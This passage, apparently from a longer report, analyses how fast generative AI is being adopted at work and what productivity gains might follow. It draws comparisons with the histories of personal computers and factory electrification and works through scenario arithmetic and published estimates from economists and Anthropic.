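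AI use is also spread more evenly across occupations than computer use was. In 1984, more than half of workers in three of the twelve occupation groups used computers, while fewer than a tenth did in two others. In late 2024, between 15 and 50 percent of workers in every group used AI. Even in blue-collar jobs, 22 percent of workers used it that August, according to the NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Still, occupations that adopted computers early also tended to adopt AI early, as did industries, with correlations of 0.66 across occupations and 0.71 across industries.

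Early differences in computer use between occupations and industries lasted for decades. If AI follows the same pattern, the groups that use it little today may stay behind for a long time, even as their use grows.

### Why a fast start says little about the ceiling

The spread of a new technology often looks like a stretched letter S. A few people try it, then many follow, and growth slows when most of those who want it have it. Researchers usually describe this with a logistic curve:

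*A* = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*r* × (*t* − *m*)))

Here *A* is the adoption rate at time *t*, and *K* is the ceiling it approaches. The midpoint *m* is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling, which is also when it grows fastest. The number *r* sets how steep the curve is.

Fitting this curve to the AI data does not reliably determine the ceiling, because very different ceilings fit almost equally well. The table shows two logistic curves that pass through the RPS readings for November 2024 and May 2026. One has a ceiling of 60 percent of workers (*r* = 0.70 a year) and the other 90 percent (*r* = 0.43).

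| Date | Actual (%) | Curve with a 60% ceiling (%) | Curve with a 90% ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| May 2025 | 35.1 | 36.2 | 35.6 |
| August 2025 | 37.4 | 38.6 | 37.9 |
| November 2025 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| February 2026 | 43.4 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| May 2026 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| May 2028 | – | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| May 2030 | – | 58.8 | 76.7 |

Between November 2024 and May 2026, the two curves never differ by more than 0.7 percentage points. This gap is too small to detect with the survey, because the typical chance error in a single wave is larger. By 2030, the curves differ by 18 points.

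Both curves predict about 47 percent for August 2026, well above the survey's 40.5 percent. If that fall is real, the ceiling could be lower than in either curve.

The logistic curve may also be the wrong shape. These two curves imply that between 12 and 16 percent of workers were already using generative AI for their jobs on the day ChatGPT came out, which can't be right. AI use must have jumped in the first year or so and then grown more slowly. Internet use didn't follow a logistic curve either. It grew by about 8 percentage points a year between years two and seven, by only about 1 point a year until year 20, and then faster again.

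Forecasts for businesses have the same weakness. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to data from Ramp, a corporate credit card provider. Nearly 40 percent of businesses were paying for AI products at the time, and the curve projected about 80 percent by 2028. Epoch AI calls the fit naive and warns that Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters, even after adjusting for industry.

### The dispute over "AI as Normal Technology"

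Narayanan objected to the adoption comparison soon after it first appeared. Goldman (2024) reports in *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption* that he called the paper a "hype case study". He said its figure of 40 percent of adults would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a limerick once in the past month. Only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved AI. He saw "a glacial pace of adoption" compared with what AI's promoters had predicted, and added that people who spent thousands of dollars on early PCs didn't use them just once a month.

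Narayanan later made the objection part of a larger argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he wrote with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy profoundly but slowly. They distinguish between AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications. They expect the large economic effects to take decades because adoption can lag far behind even when methods improve quickly.

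A follow-up in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology summarizes the point as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. The follow-up also cites a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024.

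They especially criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription. The chart also stops after two months, and ChatGPT apparently took about another year to go from 100 to 200 million users.

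Epoch AI cites the same chart in support of the opposite conclusion, but it also has better evidence. It found that American households had been adopting new consumer technologies faster over time, and it extended that trend to 2022. On that trend, a typical technology launched in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of households and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch estimates that 10 percent of Americans used ChatGPT every week within two years of its launch, and 30 percent did about six months later. The comparison is rough, because it compares individuals with households and a free website with appliances that people had to buy. But ChatGPT reached both levels about four times as fast as the trend predicted, and those differences would have to be very large to explain that gap.

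Neither side can settle whether workers use AI as heavily as they used computers, because the Census Bureau didn't ask in 1984 how many hours people spent using computers. In May 2026, AI assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours. To match that, the 25 percent of workers who used computers in 1984 would have had to use them for a quarter of their working time on average, or ten hours in a 40-hour week. Secretaries with word processors may have spent more time than that, and a shop manager who checked the stock once a day much less. Narayanan's remark about early PC owners is plausible, but he can't show that computers took up more of the working week than AI does at the same age.

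*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the online forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison with PCs. It argues that AI is more like social media, search engines or smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. If AI belongs with other products that spread quickly over existing devices and networks, its speed is less unusual than the PC comparison makes it look, which helps Narayanan and Kapoor's case more than it weakens it. The reply also argues that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own systems. This is a good point, and it matters more as businesses hand whole tasks to AI agents.

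Data from the two years since Narayanan's first criticism support parts of both positions. The estimate of work hours he cited was too low, and daily use at work doubled in Gallup's polls between the spring of 2025 and August 2026, a pace that is hard to call glacial. But the average user spends about as many hours a week with AI as in late 2024, although the models have become far more capable. One would expect this from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and adoption.

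Some evidence suggests that individual users made heavier use of AI in the first two years. Epoch AI cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the volume of text passing through the company's systems grew 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024. The number of ChatGPT users grew only about threefold, so the volume per user may have risen by a factor of up to 20. But the models' answers may have become longer, and the total includes text from software that other companies built on OpenAI's models, so the time each user spent may have risen much less.

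The LessWrong reply also allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the speed of adoption. Its deeper disagreement is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about how much AI will eventually change things. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to stay marginal either. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will become part of most knowledge work, as the internet has, but adds that the internet took a few decades to do so and had small effects on productivity.

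## Why electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, drawing on the history of electricity. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity didn't rise sharply until after 1919. Productivity was similarly slow to rise after the introduction of computers. The usual explanation is that neither technology raised productivity much until firms reorganized their work around it, which took far longer than buying the equipment. If the same is true of AI, the current saving of about 2 percent of working hours is a poor guide to the eventual gain.

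### Forty years of electric motors

The economic historian Paul David made the comparison between electricity and computers famous in a 1990 essay, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) defended the comparison against critics and set limits on it.

Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* compiles figures on the power that drove factory machines and on factory output. The growth rates in the table come from Devine's index of output per hour.

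| Year | Electric motors' share of machine power (%) | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years (% a year) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5 | 1.4 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53 | 1.1 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78 | 5.6 | 74.5 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of machine power in factories rose from 5 to 53 percent, yet growth in output per hour slowed slightly. In the following decade, output per hour grew about five times as fast. Output per unit of capital, such as buildings and machines, also began to rise after falling for forty years.

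### From one large motor to many small ones

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' reports from the time to show what changed. Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

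Many early users of electricity replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

Other factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. One department could now work overtime without turning the shafts in all the others, and factories typically saved 20 to 25 percent of their coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even at the top of both ranges the saving was tiny:

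25% × 3% = 0.75 percent of total costs

The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, called unit drive. With no shafts overhead, managers could place machines in the order the work moved. Cranes could travel above the floor, the rooms were brighter and cleaner, and operators could better control each machine's speed. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. People who speak at engineering meetings about their new equipment probably describe the better cases. Still, these gains were many times larger than any saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works claimed that he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

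Much of today's AI use resembles the Taftville mill. Employees have a chatbot, but their jobs, deadlines and approvals are the same as before.

### Why factories waited

Engineers knew the advantages of unit drive by 1901, but it became the most common arrangement only in the late 1910s and 1920s. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mainly to the many existing factories that still worked well enough, since a firm would lose money by scrapping one to build an electric plant. A shoe factory in Maine still used ceiling shafts in 1962, although by then an electric motor turned them.

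Unit drive also needed more equipment. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be fairly small, while an individual motor must handle its machine's peak load. Devine found that unit drive often took five to seven times as much motor capacity. The machines had to change too. As late as 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for individual motors.

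Cheap electricity also arrived late. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. By 1919, they were buying electricity for 57 percent of it from utilities, whose large power stations had brought prices down. By David's figures, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920.

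Even when power was cheap, factory owners had to work out how to use it. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and sending engineers, free of charge, to install them properly. The company stood to gain, because customers who got little out of electricity would not buy much of it.

### How much of the surge came from reorganization?

Could the spread of motors alone explain the timing? David notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. A simple version shows why. If a new method cuts costs by a share *s*, and a share *D* of production uses it, then over a short period

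productivity growth ≈ *s* × (increase in *D*) ÷ (1 − *s* × *D*)

New technologies often spread fastest around the halfway mark. The divisor keeps shrinking as *D* rises, so the peak comes a little later than that.

The pace of adoption alone does not explain the electricity figures well. Electric motors' share of machine power rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s. If electrification had always cut costs by 25 percent, it would have raised productivity by about 8 percent in each decade. Output per hour actually rose by 12 percent in the 1910s and 72 percent in the 1920s. Either motors raised productivity far more in the second decade, as the explanation based on factory reorganization implies, or something else was raising it.

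Both seem to be true. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Output per unit of capital also improved more in the industries that electrified more. But even if every factory in the country had gained Crocker's 30 percent within that decade, this would have been less than half of the 72 percent.

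The other main cause David and Wright give is expensive labor. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. The First World War and then new immigration laws ended this, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers had more reason to save labor, and they hired more carefully and kept workers longer. They were also investing heavily in new plants, and Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading.

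Other countries help to separate these causes. Between 1913 and 1924, industrial wages rose about as fast in Britain as in the United States, relative to wholesale prices. Yet total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 percent a year before the war to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, while the American rate reached 5.3 percent in the 1920s, so high wages were evidently not enough to produce growth like America's. In Japan, where small motors let many workshops use machines for the first time, the rate rose from 2.2 percent a year in the 1910s to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2 percent. Productivity grew faster in all three economies as they electrified, despite their differences, which is decent evidence that electricity mattered but can't show how much.

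Most of this evidence comes from totals for whole industries. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) instead used records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. This supports the view that electricity itself helped, but comparing manufacturers doesn't show how much of the national surge it caused.

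### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists now call this the Solow paradox or the productivity paradox. David's figures show that US output per hour grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3 percent from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8 percent from 1988 to 1996. Growth had slowed just as offices were filling with computers. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David observed that someone in 1900 could have said much the same about dynamos.

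One explanation is that computers were less common than they looked. They provided 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. David therefore estimated that computers in the late 1980s had progressed roughly as far as factory electrification had at the beginning of the twentieth century, about twenty years before the surge in productivity.

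The economist Daniel Sichel, whose estimate David cites, calculated what so small a stock could contribute. Between 1987 and 1993, hardware earned about 0.9 percent of national income and software 0.7 percent, while the amounts in use grew by about 17 and 15 percent a year:

(17% × 0.9%) + (15% × 0.7%) ≈ 0.26 percentage points of growth a year

A contribution of that size is hard to see in national statistics, and AI may be making a similar one now. But as David objects, a small contribution doesn't explain why the rest of productivity growth collapsed.

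David himself put more emphasis on how firms used computers. Many companies bought personal computers and used them as terminals for the old mainframe, much as factories had attached motors to the old shafts. Computers also created work, because an office now needed style sheets, file servers, backups and someone to fix the machines to send a letter. A letter could therefore cost more than before. David had no figures for how common this was, because few companies tracked the cost of such tasks.

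From 1995 to 2004, US output per hour rose by about 3 percent a year, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades. Economists who divide growth among its sources generally credit information technology (IT) with about half of the speed-up or more. Some of IT's contribution came from rapid progress in making computers and chips rather than from using them. After 2004, growth fell back to roughly its earlier pace.

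### The productivity J-curve

Part of such a delay may be a flaw in the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that a firm adopting a major new technology also has to invest in things such as training and new procedures. National accounts count a new machine as investment, which is part of output, but mostly leave out these other investments. Official productivity is therefore too low while firms reorganize. Later, when the reorganization raises output, the statistics include the extra output but not the investment that produced it, so productivity growth looks too high.

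Suppose staff at the invented building-supply firm work 20,000 hours a year and produce $50 of output an hour. In the second and third years, they spend 1,000 hours a year rebuilding the ordering process around AI. From the fourth year on, they produce 8 percent more per hour.

| Year | Hours spent reorganizing | Output per hour in official statistics | Output per hour if reorganization counts as investment |
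|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 2 | 1,000 | $47.50 | $50.00 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $47.50 | $50.00 |
| 4 | 0 | $54.00 | $54.00 |

Productivity was flat for three years and then rose by 8 percent. The official figures instead show a fall of 5 percent followed by a rise of nearly 14 percent, which looks a little like a J on a chart.

Even the 8 percent overstates the gain in efficiency. The firm put $100,000 worth of staff time into the new process and now gets an extra $80,000 a year. If it had spent $100,000 on a machine instead, wear and interest might have cost $20,000 a year. Statisticians would have credited $20,000 of the extra output to the machine and only the remaining $60,000, or 6 percent, to greater efficiency. Because they didn't record the staff time as an investment, measured total factor productivity rises by the full 8 percent.

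For computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Official statistics therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, decades after firms began buying computers. That is too little to explain the slowdown after 2004, which was more than one percentage point. In 2018 the same economists found that AI's effect on the measurements was small but growing.

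A J-curve could hide all the gains from generative AI only if workers put all the time they save, about two hours a week for the average user, into learning the tools and reorganizing their work. Some surely do this, but in the Korean survey described earlier, workers took a good part of their saved time as breaks.

The theory's weakness is that it fits poor productivity figures as well as good ones. A dip could be the bottom of a J-curve, or it could mean that firms wasted money on a tool that doesn't help. Researchers have to look at what firms are doing during the dip to tell which it is.

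### What happened in factories that adopted AI

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to collect data from American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They found that factories using AI became significantly less productive at first and gained only later. They attribute the losses to real adjustment costs, not only to faulty measurement. The factories bought more robots, cut jobs and had more half-finished goods on hand.

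The Census Bureau's version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* reports that profitability fell too. Lower profits alone wouldn't show that production was disrupted, since firms record training as a cost whether or not it will pay off. The half-finished goods are better evidence because they suggest that work was stalling partway through production. MIT Sloan quotes McElheran as saying that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires are especially hard for established firms.

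Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. A manager deciding whether to adopt AI can't know whether the factory will be one of these survivors, so the average gain from adopting is lower than the survivors' growth suggests.

These results may not apply to chatbots. The data end a year before ChatGPT's release, and the AI studied worked inside production processes, where a bad installation can delay every later step. An accountant who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can ignore it. Chatbots used that way should cause smaller losses than industrial AI, but for the same reason they may bring smaller gains until firms build them into their work processes.

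### Having a technology and using it heavily

Many people use AI, but for few hours, and the closest historical parallel comes from comparisons between countries. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* distinguishes between how late a country adopts a technology and how much of it the country eventually uses. Suppose two countries both get their first tractors in 1950, but fifty years later one has a tractor for every five farm workers and the other has one for every five hundred. A chart of when each country first adopted tractors would not show this difference.

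Comin and Mestieri studied 25 major technologies over two centuries and found that the delay before poor countries adopt a new technology has shrunk toward that of rich countries, but the gap in how heavily the two groups use it has widened. In their model, these two changes account for 80 percent of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. Late adoption mattered a great deal in the nineteenth century, according to the abstract of the 2018 journal version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018).

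Generative AI is ahead of the personal computer in adoption, but on this evidence early adoption does not guarantee heavy use. American factories had a similar gap between adoption and heavy use before chatbots. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and found that 22.8 percent used some AI in 2021, but the rate was far lower when weighted by how intensively they used it.

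The parallel is limited because Comin and Mestieri compare where countries end up after generations, while generative AI has been in wide use for four years. The 80 percent figure also depends on a model in which technology drives income. Poor schools or unreliable power could hold down both a country's income and its use of technology. If so, more machines alone would raise income less than the model implies.

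### Would AI take as long?

Factories had used electric motors for about 36 years before productivity surged, and the IBM PC had been on sale for 14 years by 1995. David warns against using such intervals to forecast. He thought the historical record in 1990 was enough to conclude that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come.

The comparison also suffers from selection bias, since people cite electricity because it eventually raised productivity. Technologies that never transformed the economy can start slowly too. David recalls promises that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter, but it never brought a comparable surge in productivity. An enthusiast in 1970 could have used the history of the electric motor to argue that nuclear power's gains were merely late. David and Wright themselves worry that economists' lists of general-purpose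 technologies, one of which includes lasers, have grown too long to be credible.

If AI brings a surge, it could come sooner than electricity's did. AI is software, so a firm can try a new way of working without tearing down a building, and return to the old way if the new one fails. Firms can also copy each other. British factories were as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, although Britain had built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright attribute this quick catch-up to Britain being able to follow a pioneer without repeating its mistakes.

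Falling prices are a weaker argument. The economist Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison, arguing that computers had become cheaper much faster than electricity had. David replied that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, less than the 10 percent a year for electricity in the 1910s. More importantly, the pace of change depended on how hard it was to alter everything around the new technology. A chatbot subscription already costs little compared with its user's salary, so a further price cut would remove few of the remaining obstacles. Cheaper computing matters more for agents that run for hours.

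The best reason to expect a shorter delay is that AI can help with the reorganization. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redraw a factory's floor plan, an AI agent can write the software that connects a firm's order book to its warehouse, draft the new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. AI companies also have the same incentive as Detroit Edison to send engineers to their customers.

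But much of a reorganization requires people to agree on matters such as who is responsible for an error, which jobs disappear and what a regulator will accept. Rapid progress can even slow reorganization. David argued that constant innovation in computers kept offices from settling into efficient routines. An insurer has a good reason to put off redesigning its claims department around this year's AI, because it may have to do it again in two years.

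Established firms may be the slowest to benefit from AI. Electric utilities had much less success selling power to manufacturers that already generated their own than to those building new plants. If AI follows that pattern, part of the productivity gain will come only as new firms, organized around AI from the start, grow and take business from old ones.

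## How far AI use could grow

AI assisted 5.3 percent of working hours in August 2026. Its use has room to grow into only part of the other 94.7 percent, because much of that time goes into physical or face-to-face work. Equitable Growth found no one who regularly used generative AI to inspect electrical systems for defects, measure patients or prepare treatment areas. Hours of use can also fall when AI improves, because people finish sooner with a faster tool and may need only a few minutes to direct an agent that works alone. It is therefore more useful to ask how much time AI could save than how many hours people could spend using it.

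### If everyone used AI

Three figures from Harvard University's tracker are enough for a rough calculation. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of workers used AI for their jobs, it assisted 5.3 percent of all hours, and it saved 2.1 percent. The average user therefore spent 13.1 percent of the week with AI and saved about 0.4 hours per hour of use. If every worker did the same:

- hours assisted = 100% × 13.1% = 13.1 percent
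- hours saved = 13.1% × 0.4 = 5.2 percent

If everyone then spent twice as much of the week using AI, workers would use it for about 26 percent of their hours and save about 10 percent of their hours. The table also includes two cases with more cautious assumptions. In one, adoption levels off at 60 percent of workers. In the other, everyone uses AI, but new users use it half as much as today's users.

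| Scenario | Workers using AI (%) | Average user's hours assisted (%) | All hours assisted (%) | All hours saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 40.5 | 13.1 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Adoption stops at 60 percent | 60 | 13.1 | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| Everyone, newcomers at half depth | 100 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Everyone, today's depth | 100 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| Everyone, double today's depth | 100 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 10.4 |

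The 5.2 percent figure doesn't depend on the survey's rough estimate of hours of use, because dividing hours saved by the adoption rate gives the same answer. The odd August wave makes little difference either, since the May figures give 4.8 percent. But the calculation relies entirely on workers' own estimates of the time they save. Replacing those estimates with the 27 percent gain from early trials lowers the savings from universal adoption to 3.5 percent of hours.

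It also assumes that people who don't use AI would get as much out of it as those who do. In 2025, users in blue-collar jobs and personal services spent about 13 percent of their hours with AI, much like users elsewhere, so occupation may not be the obstacle. But these users are probably unusual for their occupations. A foreman who writes bids and orders materials has more use for a chatbot than a bricklayer does, and is more likely to have one already. In most jobs, the people with the most to gain tend to start using AI first. Office and administrative staff may be an exception, since few of them use AI but those who do use it heavily.

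Doubling the depth of use is a much stronger assumption. It would mean that the average worker, including cooks and nurses, spends ten and a half hours of a 40-hour week using AI. That share of working hours is 1.7 times the average for people in computing jobs in May 2026.

The additional hours may also save less time than the first ones if people already use AI where it helps most. In November 2024, occupation groups that spent 10 percentage points more of their hours with AI saved 1.7 points more of their hours. The difference was 3.5 points in a later chart, from slides Bick and colleagues presented in November 2025. At those rates, doubling the depth of use would bring total savings to between 7.4 and 9.8 percent of hours, rather than 10.4 percent.

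If everyone used AI equally, the share of hours saved would be two and a half times as high as now, rising from 2.1 to 5.2 percent, but the potential gain in output would not quite double, from about 1.6 to 3.0 percent. The gain in output would rise less because AI users now earn more than average, which makes the estimated gain from their saved hours larger. With equal use, they would earn the average wage, and the gain would be 5.2 percent of hours times a labor share of 0.57.

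### Adding up the tasks

These scenarios treat all work as alike. Equitable Growth uses a more detailed formula that adds up the gain from each task:

productivity gain = Σ (*ω* × *a* × *g*)

For each task, *ω* is the task's share of all work in the economy, *a* is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and *g* is how much more those people get done with AI. The formula multiplies these three numbers for each task, and Σ means adding up the results.

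An economy with only three kinds of work shows how the formula behaves:

| Work | Share of all work (%) | Use AI for it (%) | Gain from using AI (%) | Contribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and records | 20 | 50 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Dealing with customers | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Driving and loading | 40 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | | 3.8 |

If everyone who writes and keeps records used AI for those tasks, the total would rise from 3.8 to 6.8 percent. It would rise by the same amount if adoption stayed at 50 percent and the gain from using AI doubled. If both happened, the total would be 12.8 percent, because the two improvements multiply. Driving and loading, which make up 40 percent of the work, would still contribute nothing.

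The RPS estimates the first two quantities, although it counts how many people do a task, not how long they spend on it. Figures for the gain from using AI have to come from trials, workers' estimates or exposure scores.

The formula also assumes that the contributions add up, so a firm that writes proposals twice as fast shows a gain even if it can't deliver any more orders. This hardly matters for small gains, but it can lead to serious overestimates for large ones.

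### Four ways for the gain to grow

From this formula, the economists derive four channels through which generative AI could raise productivity further.

One way AI use could grow is through learning, as people who become comfortable with AI may use it for more of their work. There is a lot of room for this, since most tasks have adoption rates below 50 percent. But the likely gain among people who already use AI is small. The average user has AI help with roughly two tasks. If every current user added 0.43 tasks, the difference between experienced and newer users, and hours rose in proportion, they would spend nearly 16 percent of their week with AI instead of 13. This estimate is generous because many current users are already experienced.

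AI use could also grow if the barriers to using it for particular tasks fell. Equitable Growth's examples of what could help are AI services that comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and systems whose output an auditor can check. More practical barriers may also explain why only 10.7 percent of people who estimate project costs use AI for it, compared with the 27.8 percent one would expect from the task's exposure score. The economists suggest that tasks like this may require access to the organization's own data, new equipment or a costly reorganization. For example, a contractor's chatbot can't produce a good estimate if the prices from past jobs are only on paper.

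Better AI raises the gain for people who already use it, and it is the only one of the first three channels that still operates once everyone has adopted AI for a task. It also persuades more people to start, because the gain now exceeds the time and effort required. At the invented building-supply firm, the salesperson didn't use AI to summarize customer accounts because it would have taken 45 minutes to save 30. A model that saved 50 minutes would have made it worthwhile. So far, though, the time workers report saving per hour of use shows little sign of gains from better AI.

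The last channel is a change in the mix of tasks, which can work in either direction. If AI makes market research much cheaper, firms may want more of it, and its share of all work may grow. But AI can also shrink a task until further improvements hardly matter. Suppose a home inspector spends two hours of an eight-hour day writing reports, and AI cuts that to half an hour. A perfect AI could then save only that half hour, because the other six hours go into driving to houses and looking at them. Equitable Growth's formula isn't designed to predict whether a task's share will grow or shrink.

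### Published estimates

Economists and AI companies have published estimates of the eventual gain that range from less than 1 percent to more than 25 percent. Most of these estimates use a version of the same formula, so the differences come from the inputs.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives one of the lowest estimates of how much AI could raise productivity. It uses Hulten's theorem, under which the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on them. Total factor productivity would then rise by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Acemoglu lowers this figure to 0.53 percent because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. AI will probably save less on harder tasks, where a good decision depends on the context and there is often no objective measure of who got it right.

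In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that an early version of Acemoglu's paper leaves out gains from better science because they may take more than ten years. If large gains come in years 10 to 15, Cowen argued, the estimate is misleading even if it is literally correct. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses 0.66 percent as a limit on what AI can ever do, but it doesn't help much in predicting what AI will do for office work by the early 2030s.

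RPS answers from late 2024 suggest that Acemoglu's figure for the share of work done with AI, 4.6 percent, is already out of date. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) re-estimates another part of his calculation, the gain from using AI. It describes experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with the help of language models. It then projects the gains from larger models forward and arrives at an average boost of 175 percent over the coming decade, compared with Acemoglu's 27 percent. This would raise productivity by about 20 percent in ten years.

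The larger boost accounts for only part of that increase. With Acemoglu's share of work, it would give

4.6% × 175% × 0.57 = 4.6 percent

AI has to assist with about a fifth of all work to reach 20 percent. The calculation therefore seems to include nearly everything AI could help with, while Acemoglu counted only what firms could profitably automate.

The formula is also less reliable for a boost this large. If a fifth of the work goes 2.75 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, working time falls by 12.7 percent. People could then produce 14.6 percent more in the same hours, or about 8 percent more after multiplying by labor's share. The other 12 percentage points in the formula's estimate depend on the extra research reports and analyses being useful without more of everything else.

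#### Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an interest in large estimates, but it also has data that no one else has. In *Estimating productivity gains*, Anthropic researchers Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory (2025) had Claude estimate, from 100,000 of its conversations, how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about an hour and a half on average, and AI cut that time by 80 percent.

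To extend these results to the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how people in each occupation divide their time among tasks. They weighted the time savings by each occupation's share of national wages and assumed no savings for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. They estimate that if, within ten years, all workers use today's models for the tasks that did appear, US labor productivity will grow by an additional 1.8 percentage points a year, or about 20 percent over the decade.

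Most of the gap between this estimate and the survey-based scenario comes from the 80 percent figure for time saved per task. RPS users' answers imply a saving of about 29 percent. With that figure, Anthropic's method would give a gain of about 4 percent over the decade, a little less than the 5.2 percent of hours saved in the scenario where everyone uses AI as today's users do. The two estimates are therefore fairly close on how much work AI can help with.

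The surveys are probably closer to the truth on that point. In one example, Claude estimated that users took 11 minutes to develop a curriculum that would otherwise have taken four and a half hours. The 11 minutes don't include any time teachers later spent correcting the curriculum or adapting it to their classes. Anthropic acknowledges this omission and notes that randomized trials have mostly found smaller savings.

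Claude's estimates of how long tasks take are also imprecise. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, they correlated at 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, since Claude saw only a title and a short description. But the test covered only how long tasks take without AI, so it doesn't show how well Claude estimates the time people spend on them with AI.

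Anthropic itself roughly halved the estimated gain two months later, to about 1.0 percentage point a year. The new figure, from its January 2026 report, accounts for how often Claude succeeds, which the report put at 70 percent for tasks that need less than a high school education and 66 percent for college-level ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.2 points and attributes a further adjustment to tasks that AI can't speed up.

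The same report introduced "effective AI coverage", the share of a worker's day that Claude could successfully handle. This can differ a lot from the share of tasks Claude covers. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, entering data from documents, takes up most of their day. It covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

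#### What AI could do and what people use it for

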